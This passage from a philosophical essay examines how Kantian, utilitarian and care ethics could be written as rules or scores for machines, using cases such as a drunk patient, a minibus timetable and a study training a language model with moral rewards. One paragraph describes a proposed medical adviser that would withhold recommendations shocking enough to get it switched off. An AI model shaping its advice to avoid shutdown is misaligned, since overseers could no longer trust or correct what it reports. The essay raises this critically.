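The best Kantian case for serving Mia is that refusing her would be paternalistic. Kant says that I can benefit other people only according to their idea of happiness, not mine, and he doubts that a master who looks after his serf as he thinks best is being beneficent at all. The objection is more pressing because Mia is injured and can't fetch the bottle herself, so she goes without if the robot refuses. But Kant makes an exception for children and the mentally deranged, and given what he says about drunkenness, it seems reasonable to extend it to a very drunk person until she sobers up. He also wrote a model school lesson in which the teacher asks whether the pupil would give a drunkard wine, and the right answer is no. That lesson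 is about distributing happiness wisely, not nursing, so it supports refusal only indirectly. Still, Kant's texts as a whole favour refusing, or at least don't support the claim that refusing is unequivocally wrong.

The autonomy principle of Kim and colleagues suggests that the robot would need to know what Mia wants when she is sober, which Genet has no field for. In their example, someone drags a pedestrian out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed. This is coercion, but it doesn't violate her autonomy, because her plan was to cross the road *if no cars were coming*. Refusing Mia would be similar if her settled plan were to drink only when it didn't endanger her recovery, and even more so if she had asked the robot, while sober, to turn down requests like this one. If she had said instead that she understood the risk and wanted to go on drinking, the Kantian argument for refusing would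 be much weaker.

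## Utilitarianism written as a scoring rule

A utilitarian robot looking after Mia would have no use for her maxim. It would estimate how much better or worse off each person would be if it brought her another drink and if it refused, then choose the move with the higher total. The rule is short:

```
score(move) = the sum, over every person and every possible outcome, of
              probability of the outcome × change in the person's welfare
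```

Philosophers call this total the expected value of the move. Hooker (2020) gives a simple example in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*. An act has a 40 percent chance of a result worth +5 and a 60 percent chance of one worth −3, so its expected value is 2 − 1.8, or 0.2.

### A bus that can wait

Suppose software decides when a village minibus leaves. Ana is running ten minutes late, and if the bus leaves without her, she will miss a job interview. Ben, who is already on the bus, has a toothache and a dental appointment. If the bus waits, there is a 30 percent chance that he will miss the appointment and spend the night in pain. Chloe, another passenger, would only be bored by the wait. The programmer scores a morning on which everybody arrives on time as zero and enters losses as negative numbers.

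| | Leave on time | Wait ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100% × −6 = −6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 30% × −10 = −3 |
| Chloe | 0 | 100% × −1 = −1 |
| Total | −6 | −4 |

The bus waits, since −4 is the higher total. Whether Ana overslept or stopped to help a stranger makes no difference, because only the effects of waiting count. But the programmer chose every number in the table, and changing any one of several choices reverses the verdict:

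| What the programmer changes | Leave | Wait | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −6 | −4 | Wait |
| Counts only the people on board | 0 | −4 | Leave |
| Scores pleasure instead of preference (Ana wants the job but would find it dull) | −2 | −4 | Leave |
| Decides that a point of Ben's is worth two of anyone else's | −6 | −7 | Leave |
| Stops counting at midnight (only 1 of Ana's 6 points falls today) | −1 | −4 | Leave |
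| Counts welfare after today at half its value | −3.5 | −4 | Leave |
| Raises Ben's risk from 30 to 60 percent | −6 | −7 | Leave |

The original totals are only two points apart, and some of these changes would not reverse a wider gap. Utilitarianism rules out very few of the changes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most of them logically independent of one another. One is that everybody's welfare counts. Without that claim, the same arithmetic can produce a different theory. Rautenbach and Keet imagine a kitchen robot whose obese owner asks for another batch of chocolate muffins. An egoist robot, which counts only the owner's satisfaction, bakes them. A utilitarian robot refuses because society would have to pay for the owner's health care. Utilitarians disagree about who counts as "everybody". Many include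 animals, but the utilitarian file in Genet leaves them out.

Utilitarians also disagree about what welfare is. Besides pleasure and satisfied preferences, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* mentions a third candidate, a list of things that are good for people. Pleasure is an awkward measure when a sadist enjoys whipping a victim, and preference is awkward when a person wants to drink a glass of acid because she thinks it is beer. Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* recommends preferences to programmers, arguing that other ethical systems are probably very hard to formalise. The Kantian systems of Olson and Singh suggest that this overstates the difference in difficulty. A preference formula may be easy to write, but somebody still has to find out what people want and how much.

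Measuring how much someone prefers an outcome becomes a problem as soon as there are two people. Ana's choices can show which of two things she prefers, but not whether her disappointment would be worse than Ben's toothache. Philosophers have proposed many ways to compare different people's preferences, but the Stanford entry reports that all of them have been criticized. Comparisons within one life can be hard too. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) takes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which an agent can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. The holiday is clearly worth more, but nobody can say how many apples it is worth, and adding one apple to an offer of 1,000 hardly makes the offer more tempting.

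A programmer also has to decide how far ahead to look. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) defines the true moral value of a course of action as the infinite sum of welfare at every future step, with welfare multiplied by a further discount factor between 0 and 1 for each step into the future. A real machine would stop after a fixed number of steps. Discounting can keep the infinite sum finite, but with a factor of 0.9, a benefit fifty steps away counts for about half of one percent of the same benefit now. That is hard to reconcile with the utilitarian claim that equal benefits to different people matter equally, if some of those people live later than others.

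Finally, the rule needs a source for its probabilities. Hooker lists three candidates: what the agent believes, what people around the agent believe, and what the available evidence supports. If the bus relies on an old timetable that puts Ben's risk at 30 percent, while live traffic data would put it at 60, then waiting is right by the bus's own estimate but wrong by the available evidence. Classic utilitarians avoided this question by judging acts by their actual consequences. A machine can't do that when it has to choose, so a program that uses expected value departs from the classic theory.

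### Jeremy

Jeremy, the program named after Bentham, leaves nearly all these questions to its user. According to *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), the user enters a description of each action and the name of a person it affects. She then chooses one of five levels of pleasure, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable" (scored 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2), and one of three levels of likelihood (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for everyone affected and displays the action with the highest total, or all the tied actions if there is more than one.

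The bus case shows how much these steps matter. Leaving would very likely be very displeasurable for Ana, which gives −1.6. Waiting would very likely be somewhat displeasurable for Chloe, which gives −0.8. Ben's night of toothache gets −2 before weighting by likelihood, but its 30 percent risk falls between two likelihood levels. Waiting scores −1.2 and wins if the user calls the risk "not very likely", but scores −1.8 and loses if she calls it "somewhat likely".

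The pleasure scale is cruder still. Nothing can score below −2, so torturing one person would score better in Jeremy than slightly annoying three people, other things being equal. Jeremy also doesn't account for how long a pleasure or pain will last, although Bentham thought that mattered. A finer scale and a question about duration would fix both faults, but the user would have to guess more precisely.

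Anderson and colleagues present Jeremy as a simplified version of hedonistic act utilitarianism. They conclude that a machine with the same data a person would need can follow the theory at least as well as people can, and perhaps better, because it can do the arithmetic strictly, treat everyone impartially and consider all the possible actions. But Jeremy gets its data from a person, who may favour her friends when she enters it and may not think of the best action.

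They want an ethical theory to be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They also concede that most ethicists think this one fails the last test, because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They therefore gave up on single-principle theories and built a system with several competing duties.

### Training a language model on a moral score

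A score can also train a machine instead of making its decisions directly. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used moral scores as rewards for Google's Gemma 2, a small language model with two billion parameters. They chose a small model because many agents will have to run on cheap devices.

The model repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. In any single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. The prompt left out the game's name and labelled the moves `action1` and `action2`, so that the model couldn't just recall what it had read about the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt also included an instruction to aim for the highest score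 in points, which training with the moral rewards sometimes had to override.

Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards:

- **Game:** the model's own points.
- **Utilitarian:** the points of both players added together.
- **Deontological** (duty-based): −3 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 for anything else.
- **Game plus deontological:** the model's own points, minus 3 for the same offence.

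The model lost 6 points for any answer other than the two permitted moves. Each training run had 1,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged results over five runs. In the main experiments, the opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move.

The model rewarded for its own points learned to defect. The utilitarian model learned to cooperate, and the deontological model avoided defecting against a cooperator nearly 100 percent of the time. The researchers also trained models on selfish rewards for 500 episodes and then on moral rewards for another 500. These models became more cooperative, though less so during training than models that had received moral rewards throughout. In later tests the two groups played similarly.

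The researchers then tested the trained models on four other two-player games with different payoffs, using new names for the moves and an opponent that played at random. They measured "moral regret", the gap between the highest moral reward available and the reward the model earned. The deontological model had very little regret by its own standard in every game. The utilitarian model beat the others by the utilitarian standard in most games, but it did worse in the three games that reward coordination. It did especially badly in one where the players need to defect to get the largest joint payoff, because it cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs or what its opponent had just done.

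The training game's payoffs help to explain this. If the other player cooperates, the joint total is 6 when the model cooperates and 4 when it defects. If the other player defects, the totals are 4 and 2. Cooperating adds 2 points either way, so a model that always cooperates gets the highest available utilitarian reward without comparing any payoffs. Tennant and colleagues also suggest that their training biased the model towards cooperation, though they allow that it may instead be unable to take the previous move into account. In both cases, the model learned to cooperate out of habit, although its reward was the sum of the payoffs. Anyone can read the reward function and object to it, as with a profile, but they can't tell from it what the trained model will do in a new game.

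The deontological model's success is also limited evidence. *MoralReason* (2025), a later study of moral training for language models, objects that the test games are too similar to the training game to prove that the model learned something general. One of Tennant and colleagues' checks supports this objection. When they kept the names of the moves but swapped their meanings, the model's behaviour changed, so what it learned was partly tied to the names.

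Computing the utilitarian reward requires both players' payoffs, or reliable estimates of them. The deontological reward is much easier to use outside a game because it requires only a record of the opponent's last move.

### Why no move is forbidden

Under a pure scoring rule, a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm. Kolker and colleagues, whose system also handles theories that forbid certain states, therefore store utilities and forbidden states in separate sets. If deceiving someone has a utility of −50, a benefit of 51 to other people justifies the deception, but if deception is a forbidden state, no benefit can justify it, at least when the outcomes are certain.

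A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty inside a score, as the combined reward in the prisoner's dilemma shows. Against a player who cooperates again, defecting earns 4 points minus the penalty of 3, which leaves 1, while cooperating earns 3, so the norm holds. But if defecting earned 7 points, the defector would keep 4, and breaking the norm would be the better move. The programmer could raise the penalty to 100, but then a reward of 104 would be enough to make defecting better. To make the norm hold whatever the reward, she would have to take it out of the sum and make it a hard constraint.

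Many critics think it is a serious flaw that utilitarianism rules out no action in advance, and many utilitarians reply that an absolute ban can be just as bad when the stakes are high enough. A machine's numbers may also be wrong, and if the score is the only safeguard, a single overestimated benefit can justify a terrible act.

### Rule lists and cut-offs

Everything so far has followed act utilitarianism. For a rule-utilitarian profile, a programmer could score the rules in advance, and the machine would need only the resulting list.

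Suppose the bus company compares two policies over a year: always waiting for latecomers and always leaving on time. If the bus always waits, more passengers will turn up late and nobody will be able to rely on the timetable. Leaving on time may well do more good over the year, even though waiting would do more good this morning. The act-utilitarian bus waits for Ana, and the rule-utilitarian bus leaves without her. The rule-utilitarian bus has a list of forbidden moves, but the list depends on a forecast of how passengers will respond to each policy, so better data could change it.

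A satisficing profile keeps the scores but accepts any move that meets a cut-off. With a cut-off of −7, the bus may make either move, and with −5 it has to wait. With −3, neither move passes, so the file also needs a fallback. The machine doesn't have to find the best move, but utilitarianism doesn't determine what the cut-off should be.

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* proposes an agent of this kind, a medical adviser called HedonMed that nobody has built. HedonMed would find every course of action that is good enough and carry out any one of them. An action is good enough if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. This condition is much stricter than it sounds, because both of the bus's moves fail it by leaving somebody worse off. The paper departs from the condition in its final sentence, which gives such agents only "the duty to produce the greatest good", the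 maximising view.

A fourth version would rank acts without labeling any of them right or wrong. According to PhilPapers' *Varieties of Consequentialism*, scalar consequentialists hold that acts are only better or worse than one another.

### What the machine can measure

Critics of all these profiles can object that a computer adds up whatever its designers have managed to measure rather than welfare itself, and the two can diverge. Naser (2025), in *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning*, observes that systems trained on a reward often optimize an easily measured substitute for the intended result. His example is recommendation software that optimizes for engagement and so promotes addictive use.

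The minibus could have the same fault. Its computer probably records when it leaves each stop, but not who was running towards it. If the company scored the bus on punctuality, leaving would always score higher than waiting, and Ana's interview wouldn't appear in the figures. The substitution is harmless in the prisoner's dilemma, where nothing matters except the points. But the reward called "utilitarian" adds up points, and it could keep that name even if the points stood for money or clicks.

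Utilitarians can reasonably reply that their theory was never meant to be a set of instructions. It is a standard of rightness, meaning an account of what makes an act right. A decision procedure is a method for choosing what to do, and the best method may not refer to the standard at all. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, uses the term "indirect utilitarianism" for views that separate the two and associates them with R. M. Hare and Peter Railton. On such a view, a poor measure of welfare is a fault in one procedure, and it counts as a fault by the theory's own standard because people end up worse off.

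Hooker's argument against constant calculation adds detail to this reply. People often don't know what their options are, what might result from them, or how good or likely those results would be. Finding out can take more time and effort than it is worth. A man who spends months deciding which of two cheap bicycles to buy, and walks to work in the meantime, loses more than he could gain from choosing the better one. People also make mistakes in arithmetic and bias the figures in their own favour. And if everybody knew that others would lie, steal or break promises whenever their calculations favoured it, nobody could trust anyone. Nearly all consequentialists therefore recommend that people mostly follow familiar rules against such acts.

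Some of these reasons are weaker for a machine, which makes fewer arithmetic mistakes and needn't favour itself, although it may still inherit its designers' bias. Ignorance and trust remain problems. A household robot that lied whenever lying scored higher would be as hard to live with as a person who did the same, and accurate calculations would do little to reassure someone who couldn't check them.

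HedonMed would combine the two methods. When it predicted that it couldn't finish its calculations in time, it would fall back on rules of thumb taken from Hare's theory, then replace their verdict once it had the time and information to finish. This is a sensible way to cope with deadlines, but it doesn't solve the problem of trust, since a patient could never be sure that a rule would still apply tomorrow. HedonMed would also withhold any recommendation so shocking that its users would agree to switch the system off, so a doctor who read its advice wouldn't know whether it came from the moral calculation or from an estimate of what doctors would tolerate.

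The distinction between standard and procedure also raises a problem for utilitarians. Hooker notes that it can be problematic to prescribe rules while denying that they play any part in making acts right. A machine that kept a promise because its rules required it might be following the best possible procedure and still be doing the wrong thing by the act-utilitarian standard. Its verdict of "required" would then mean only that the procedure called for the act.

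The distinction does not remove the need to measure welfare either. To judge whether the bus does more good with a punctuality score, a fixed timetable or a full calculation, the designers need some idea of how passengers fare under each. They can take their time, interviewing passengers and studying a year of journeys, whereas the bus has a few seconds. If they choose the timetable, the finished file may contain no welfare figures, and a reader could not tell that a utilitarian had written it.

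## Care ethics and the difficulty of giving it rules

A care ethicist would object to the minibus's table whatever numbers it contained. The table represents Ana as a loss of 6 points, and a driver who thinks of her that way has stopped paying attention to her. A care ethicist would object similarly to Kantian tests, which replace her name with a variable. These objections make care ethics the hardest of the three theories to write as a profile.

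### What the care ethicists wrote

Modern care ethics began with a dispute about how to measure moral development. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg divided it into six ranked stages and reserved the highest for people who reasoned from abstract principles. On his scale, women often seemed stuck at the third stage, where people mainly want to be good boys or girls. Gilligan, who studied how women approach real dilemmas, argued that they reasoned differently, not less well. According to Collins, in *Care Ethics*, these women saw conflicting responsibilities to relatives, friends, more distant people and themselves, and didn't appeal to general principles. They also described the conflicts that would remain after any solution.

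One of Gilligan's subjects, an eleven-year-old called Amy, considered whether a man should steal a drug he can't afford in order to save his wife's life. Amy looked for some other way to get the drug, such as a loan. A profile with only two actions, steal and don't steal, could not represent her answer.

In "The One Caring", in Aiken's *Feminist Ethics*, Noddings describes how caring is experienced. She calls the person who gives care the one-caring and the person who receives it the cared-for. The one-caring tries to take in what the cared-for feels, rather than asking how she would feel in his place. Noddings calls this state engrossment, and the one-caring's energy then shifts towards him. When a baby cries, his mother starts by feeling that something is wrong, not by forming a hypothesis. She says "I'm here, sweetheart", and only then looks for a clue, such as a drawn-up knee. The cared-for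 completes the caring by receiving and acknowledging it.

Held also starts from actual relationships. She thinks moral theories that treat emotion as unreliable understate how much people need it to understand what others require and to take responsibility for them.

The political theorist Joan Tronto treats care as a kind of work. She remarks that if someone claimed to care about world hunger but did nothing about it, we would think he didn't know what the word meant. *The Capacity to Care* (2026) summarises her four phases of care, each with its own moral quality. Noticing a need calls for attentiveness, taking charge of it calls for responsibility, and doing the work calls for competence. Finally, the carer needs responsiveness to find out whether the care was adequate and what new needs have emerged, which start the cycle again.

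### Why they resist general rules

Noddings tells the story of Manlius, a Roman commander who forbade his soldiers to leave camp for single combat. His son disobeyed, and Manlius had him executed. Under the law, any soldier X who disobeyed had to die, and it made no difference to Manlius that X was now "my son". Kantians would see some merit in that, since a law that ignores names prevents people from making exceptions for themselves. Noddings thinks the mistake came earlier, when Manlius wrote the law without picturing anyone it might kill. If he had thought of his son, he might have chosen a milder penalty, and other people's sons would have benefited as well.

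Noddings is also wary of a step much like the classification step, in which a carer turns another person's situation into a problem to solve. This strips the situation of its "complex and bothersome qualities", and the person's reality "becomes data". Noddings accepts that carers have to do this to make plans, but she says they must keep returning to the person, or they will end up caring about a problem instead.

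Collins distinguishes two claims that care ethicists make about principles. The first is about deliberation, or how a person decides what to do. On this view, someone who sees a toddler drowning should jump in without first consulting a principle. The second is about justification, or what makes an act right. Held claims that a child should honour her father because this particular father deserves it, for reasons in the details of their years together that no general "if" clause could capture.

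Collins accepts the first claim only in part. A carer may sympathise equally with two people, and she then needs some general way to decide whose interests come first. A nurse dividing her time among patients may have to set sympathy aside altogether. Held herself warns that treating every case as unique would "invite moral chaos".

Noddings and Tronto accept some very broad principles, such as "one should care", but consider them too empty to justify a particular act. A programmer would have the same difficulty with them, because a line reading `shouldCare` would be as unhelpful as Genet's `universallyWillable`.

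### Slote's test of empathy

In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007), Michael Slote offers the kind of criterion a violation rule needs: an act is wrong if and only if it reflects a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. *Moral Sentimentalism and the Normativity of Empathy* (2016) explains that by empathy Slote means direct emotional awareness of what another person feels. According to a review of Slote's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, neither Gilligan nor Noddings had fully engaged with the question of how to evaluate actions.

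To apply this test, a program would need as input the agent's motive, a definition of full development, and whether the act came from a shortfall. The motive is the hardest to supply. Two nurses may sit with a frightened patient in the same way, one out of concern and the other because an inspector is watching. The classification step would have to distinguish the two without any visible evidence of their motives.

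If the agent is a machine that feels nothing, then either the test makes everything it does wrong, including fetching a blanket for someone who is cold, or the test doesn't apply to it. A programmer could instead have the machine do what a fully empathic person would do. But the machine would then have to predict how such people behave, probably by learning from examples, and its owner would lose the readable rule that made a profile attractive.

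Care ethics is also hard to turn into rules when many lives are at stake. Slote allows that it can be right to save many future lives rather than rescue a few miners trapped now. Cottingham objects that once the number of future lives passes some threshold, calculation overrides empathy and the view looks consequentialist. A programmer would have to choose that threshold, and empathy is a poor guide to whether it should be 50 lives or 60.

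### Collins's dependency principle

Collins's own proposal is much closer to code:

```
if    a person has an important interest that is unfulfilled
and   the agent is capable of fulfilling it
and   fulfilling it would not cost the agent too much
then  the agent has a responsibility to fulfil it
```

The variables here are the person's interests, the importance of those interests, the agent's abilities, the burden of acting and the point at which that burden becomes too much. A robot's planning software may already estimate some of these. Collins also holds that the reason to perform a caring act is stronger when the interest is a real need, when the act is likely to succeed and when the agent's intention to help is strong, but she gives no formula for combining these three factors.

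None of the conditions in Collins's principle requires a relationship, which is surprising for care ethics, so the person in need could be a stranger. Collins deals with relationships separately, holding that a relationship creates weightier duties the more value it has to the people in it. That value depends partly on how they see the relationship and partly on whether it improves their lives. An abusive marriage can therefore have negative value overall even if the abused partner treasures it. A profile would need a field for this value, and the people in the relationship may not be the best ones to fill it in.

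Without that field, the principle is open to an objection from Edwards (2009), who examined three versions of care ethics for nurses. He concludes that care ethics is least plausible where it is distinctive, and that where it is more plausible, it is too similar to the "four principles" of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice). A programmer could classify the dependency principle under "doing good" with no noticeable difference. Collins replies to this sort of objection that other theorists may accept her claims individually, but only care ethicists combine them and make them central. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a program that contains only the dependency principle, since other theories can accept that principle too.

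### A sum over relationships

Kanwal and colleagues, who treat ethical theories as ways of economising on computation, do include relationships in their formula for care ethics. They draw the moral world as a network. Each point is a person or anything else that matters morally, and a link joins two points when the state or treatment of one can directly affect the other. Their general measure of welfare gives a score to every point and another to every link. The care formula begins with the agent, keeps everyone within a set number of links, and adds up the link scores alone:

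```
score(plan) = the sum, over every time step t up to a limit, of
              discount^t × the sum of the link scores in the neighbourhood
```

This is the same kind of arithmetic as the utilitarian rule, and some link scores give the same totals. Suppose a programmer divides each person's welfare equally among her links in the neighbourhood. A woman with a welfare of 6 and three links adds 2 to each link. Adding up the links recovers her 6, along with the welfare of everyone else who has a link. The "care" agent is then a utilitarian who ignores everyone outside the neighbourhood. Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge that their versions of the theories are caricatures, but whatever makes care ethics different would have to come from the link scores, which the formula doesn't specify.

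Other link scores can produce worse results. The paper's worked example concerns a social network in which welfare falls when individuals become more extreme and falls further when linked people disagree. In this example, the care formula would count only the disagreement, so a neighbourhood of equally extreme people would get the best possible score. If the same numbers stood for pain, five people in equal agony would score as well as five people in no pain. Kanwal and colleagues don't run the formula on this example. Better link scores would avoid the problem, but the formula doesn't require them.

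A link also represents influence, which is different from care. A landlord who could evict the agent is one link away, while an old man whom nobody visits has no links, so he adds nothing to the total.

Because the links are added together, a gain in one relationship can make up for neglect in another. Suppose Rosa can spend Saturday with her sick father or at a reunion with four friends. Visiting her father scores 5 for that link and −1 for each friendship, a total of 1. The reunion scores −3 for her father and 2 for each friendship, a total of 5, so the formula selects the reunion. Rosa may well deserve a day off, but the calculation has no separate entry for the fact that her father depends on her and her friends don't. The programmer could raise the father's score until the visit has the higher total, but that would mean deciding what Rosa owes him before running the formula.

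### Tronto's phases as a procedure

Tronto's four phases suggest a different kind of file. It would set out a routine for dealing with a person and leave most of the verdicts open:

```
notice   what does this person need, and what might I have missed?
assign   who should meet the need: me, someone closer, the person herself?
act      meet it, or find someone who can do it better
ask      did it help, and what does the person need now?
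revise   change the plan and the record of this person, then start again
```

If Mia, the drunk patient, ordered another drink, a robot following this routine would first try to find out why she wanted it. If she drinks because her evenings are lonely, the robot might ring her sister, who is closer to her and better company than the robot. Daniel Engster, another care ethicist whom Collins discusses, would approve, since he thinks care should come from the most local and personal source possible and should help people look after themselves. The next morning, once Mia was sober, the robot would ask whether the call had helped and adjust its plans for the evening. If she kept demanding the drink in the meantime, the robot would still have to serve her or refuse, and the routine doesn't specify which.

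Even so, the routine suits care ethics better than a list of forbidden moves would, because carers often fail people by not noticing something. A robot could leave Mia alone all evening without breaking any rule on an ordinary list, since it would tell no lies and injure nobody. A programmer could add a rule against neglect, but to apply it she would have to say what the robot should have noticed, which brings her back to the first step of the routine. The routine also makes the robot go back to the person, as Noddings requires, and it can add moves that nobody listed in advance, as Amy did. An inspector could also check the robot's log to see whether it had acted without asking, or had recorded a need and assigned it to nobody.

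The routine is itself a general rule, although a rule about how to find out what someone needs leaves far more open than a rule about what to do. A more serious objection is that a machine can follow the routine without caring about anyone. Lasquety-Reyes (2023), in *Computer Simulations of Ethics*, sketches a simulated parent who gathers food for a child at one step per tick while the child's health is at 50. If the child's health drops to 10, the parent speeds up to three steps, at the risk of exhaustion, or searches more dangerous ground. Years later the parent weakens and the grown child takes over. Lasquety-Reyes calls this only the procedural part of caring. He thinks a genuine simulation would also need emotion, because the cared-for has to know that the carer is not merely performing the actions. He also thinks Noddings would probably object to the whole exercise.

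Collins's account is more open to the idea that a machine could give care. She imagines Frank, an old man whose house needs looking after. A social worker called Wanda does the work because it is her job, but it still counts as care because she is trying to do what is good for Frank. If Frank's son Sean does the same work out of love, his help has extra value because it shows Frank that his son loves him. A robot might be able to care for Frank as Wanda does, provided it can have intentions, but its help couldn't have the extra value that Sean's has.

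### Favourites, unwanted help and exhausted carers

Care ethicists mostly welcome partiality within families. Collins says a man with a lonely mother in a nearby rest home has more reason to visit her than to visit the other lonely residents. Noddings pictures each of us at the centre of circles of caring, with the people we love closest, acquaintances further out and strangers beyond them.

Suppose that a robot looks after twelve residents of such a home. One has chatted to it every day for three years, and another arrived yesterday and hardly speaks. The robot has more information about the first man, so it detects more of his needs and spends more time with him, which gives it still more information about him. Nobody would blame a son for favouring one resident in this way, but a nurse who did so would be unfair to the others.

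The profile therefore has to record the machine's role. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that declines to talk about a user's loneliness, which would be out of line for a mental health screener but reasonable for a maths tutor. In the care home, the programmer would also have to add a fairness rule, such as a minimum amount of attention for every resident. Care ethicists can accept such a rule because they don't claim that their theory covers all of morality. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), a study of caregivers' views, also draws on other ethical theories, because caregivers were expected to raise concerns that care ethics alone would miss.

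The "ask" step gives some protection against paternalism, as long as the answer can change the plan. Collins adds that care has little value if it serves trivial interests or ones the recipient doesn't want served, and she counts autonomy among the important interests. But people's answers aren't always reliable. Mia, while drunk, will say the last drink helped a great deal. A resident who depends on her carer may be afraid to complain, and a baby can answer only with its body. The file needs a rule for when an answer counts. It also needs to treat "leave me alone" as a reason to stop, or the robot will investigate the refusal as another need.

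The routine fails most clearly when somebody exploits the carer, because it doesn't check the carer's own wellbeing. For example, software might share out an old man's care among his relatives by sending each task to whoever is most likely to accept it. His daughter always accepts, so she soon does everything. Her father reports that his needs are met, and each cycle adds a few more for her to meet. Collins's principle wouldn't stop this if the software applied it to one task at a time, because each task, such as a lift to the dentist or a bag of shopping, is a small enough burden to pass. The software would have to apply the principle to the combined burden of all her tasks.

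Care ethicists recognize this danger. Noddings warns that parents who live for their children risk losing themselves. She also retells the myth of Ceres, in which the harvest goddess has nothing left to sustain her and withdraws her care, so the earth dries up. *The Capacity to Care* notes that Tronto developed her framework partly because societies have long undervalued care and distributed it badly. Collins quotes Eva Feder Kittay's principle that each person should give care according to her capacity and that social institutions should support those who provide it.

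To follow Kittay, the software would keep a record for the daughter as well as for her father, ask her the same questions, and take her workload into account before assigning the next task. It would also need to let her leave. Collins holds that an exploitative relationship may still create duties, but not duties of care ethics. The robot presumably doesn't get tired, so these additions matter mainly for the people who share the work with it.

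### Care as a question, a weight or a way of listening

Published frameworks have generally used simpler methods. In *MTEST11*, a technical report from March 2026, Khan and Prithula evaluate fourteen propositions about governing AI by the standards of eleven ethical theories. For care ethics, they usually ask some version of "Does it support caring relationships?" The answer is one of seven levels, from direct support (+3) through neutral (0) to direct opposition (−3).

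The evaluator first looks for a direct match between the proposition and what the theory approves or disapproves of. If there is none, she considers what the proposition would lead to, then what it might lead to under certain conditions. If equally short chains of reasoning support different verdicts, she picks the chain whose tone matches the proposition's, so rewording the proposition could change the verdict.

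A proposition that companies must pay to retrain the workers they replace gets direct support, because it makes companies take responsibility for people they have made vulnerable. A kill switch for government authorities gets conditional support, provided they use it "with empathy and discretion". That condition largely restates the question of whether the policy supports care, since almost any policy would if people carried it out caringly.

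The care verdicts are also inconsistent. Khan and Prithula's summary table disagrees with their written explanations on seven of the fourteen. For example, the table lists direct support for the kill switch. It also lists conditional support for self-regulation by the AI industry, while the verdict in the explanation is conditional opposition. These may be clerical slips, but it is hard to tell which verdict is right because no proposition involves a particular carer or anyone in her care.

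*Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), a proposal for managing the water that AI systems use, starts closer to Tronto. It argues that responsibility must belong to somebody in particular and that communities need a way to respond. But it then expresses these ideas as a "Community Responsiveness Weight" in a formula. The weight can give a community's responses more influence, but only after somebody has listened to them and turned them into a number.

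Sileno and Zurek come closest to treating care as a procedure. In their architecture, norms and values guide an agent's actions, while care ethics applies one level up, where a group makes and revises its norms. They pair it with discourse ethics, which requires the group to consider the views of people a policy harms. Because listening may not be enough, care ethics also requires the group to set up specific protection or assistance to correct the imbalance once it recognises that someone is suffering or vulnerable.

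In the family with the scheduling software, discourse ethics would give the daughter a say in how the software assigns tasks, and care ethics would require the family to act on her answer, such as by limiting her to five tasks a week. Sileno and Zurek haven't formalised this part of their architecture, and it concerns the policies of groups, so a carer couldn't use it to decide what to do for one person this evening. But the limit it produced would be a numerical rule that a simple program could enforce.

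## Forbidden moves, thresholds and priorities

A limit of five tasks a week protects the daughter only if the software treats it as binding, which a programmer can arrange in three ways. The first is to exclude a sixth task, so that the software never assigns one while any other arrangement exists. The second is to rank the limit, say below the father's safety and above everybody's convenience. The daughter then gets a sixth task if her father would otherwise miss his heart medicine, but not to save her brother a drive, however long. The third is to give the limit a weight, such as 3 points per extra task, so that the software assigns a sixth task whenever the family gains more than 3 points from it.

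An exclusion rules out an action however small the violation. In *Specifying Agent Ethics*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire at night. Its rules came from the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology which, among other things, forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The developers had scored people's safety at +10 and having the lights on at −1, because lights use electricity. People needed the lights to see their way out, so the small bad effect was a means to the good one, and the program ruled out the evacuation. Adding the scores would have given +9. Every line of the model looked sensible on its own, and the developers couldn't at first agree on how to fix it.

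### Obeying a rule and minimising violations

A programmer who decides to exclude lies still has to settle whose lies count. Suppose a hospital's chatbot learns that a fraudulent clinic is about to deceive five patients. It could stop this by telling them, falsely, that the clinic has closed. There are two ways to write the principle against lying:

```
constraint:  reject any move in which the agent lies
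goal:        choose the move that leads to the fewest lies by anyone
```

If one false announcement by a chatbot would prevent five separate deceptions, a goal of minimising deception may require it, but a constraint against lying still forbids it. The philosopher Robert Nozick drew this distinction in 1974. He called such constraints "side constraints" because they limit what a person may do in pursuing her goals and are not goals themselves. He called a theory that instead tells people to minimise violations of rights a "utilitarianism of rights". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) classes such a theory as consequentialist, since it still judges an act by the state of affairs that results.

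Side constraints have a well-known difficulty. If lying is wrong, five lies seem worse than one, and it is odd for a rule against lying to result in more lies. Some defenders reply that wrongs to different people don't add up, because nobody suffers the total. The encyclopedia points out that if wrongs to different people can't be added, then harms can't be either, and there is no reason to save five people rather than one. Another reply is that a moral rule both gives a reason to follow it and disqualifies some of the reasons for breaking it, so the chatbot isn't allowed to weigh the five lies at all. This fits how people treat promises, though it needs an account of which reasons a rule can disqualify.

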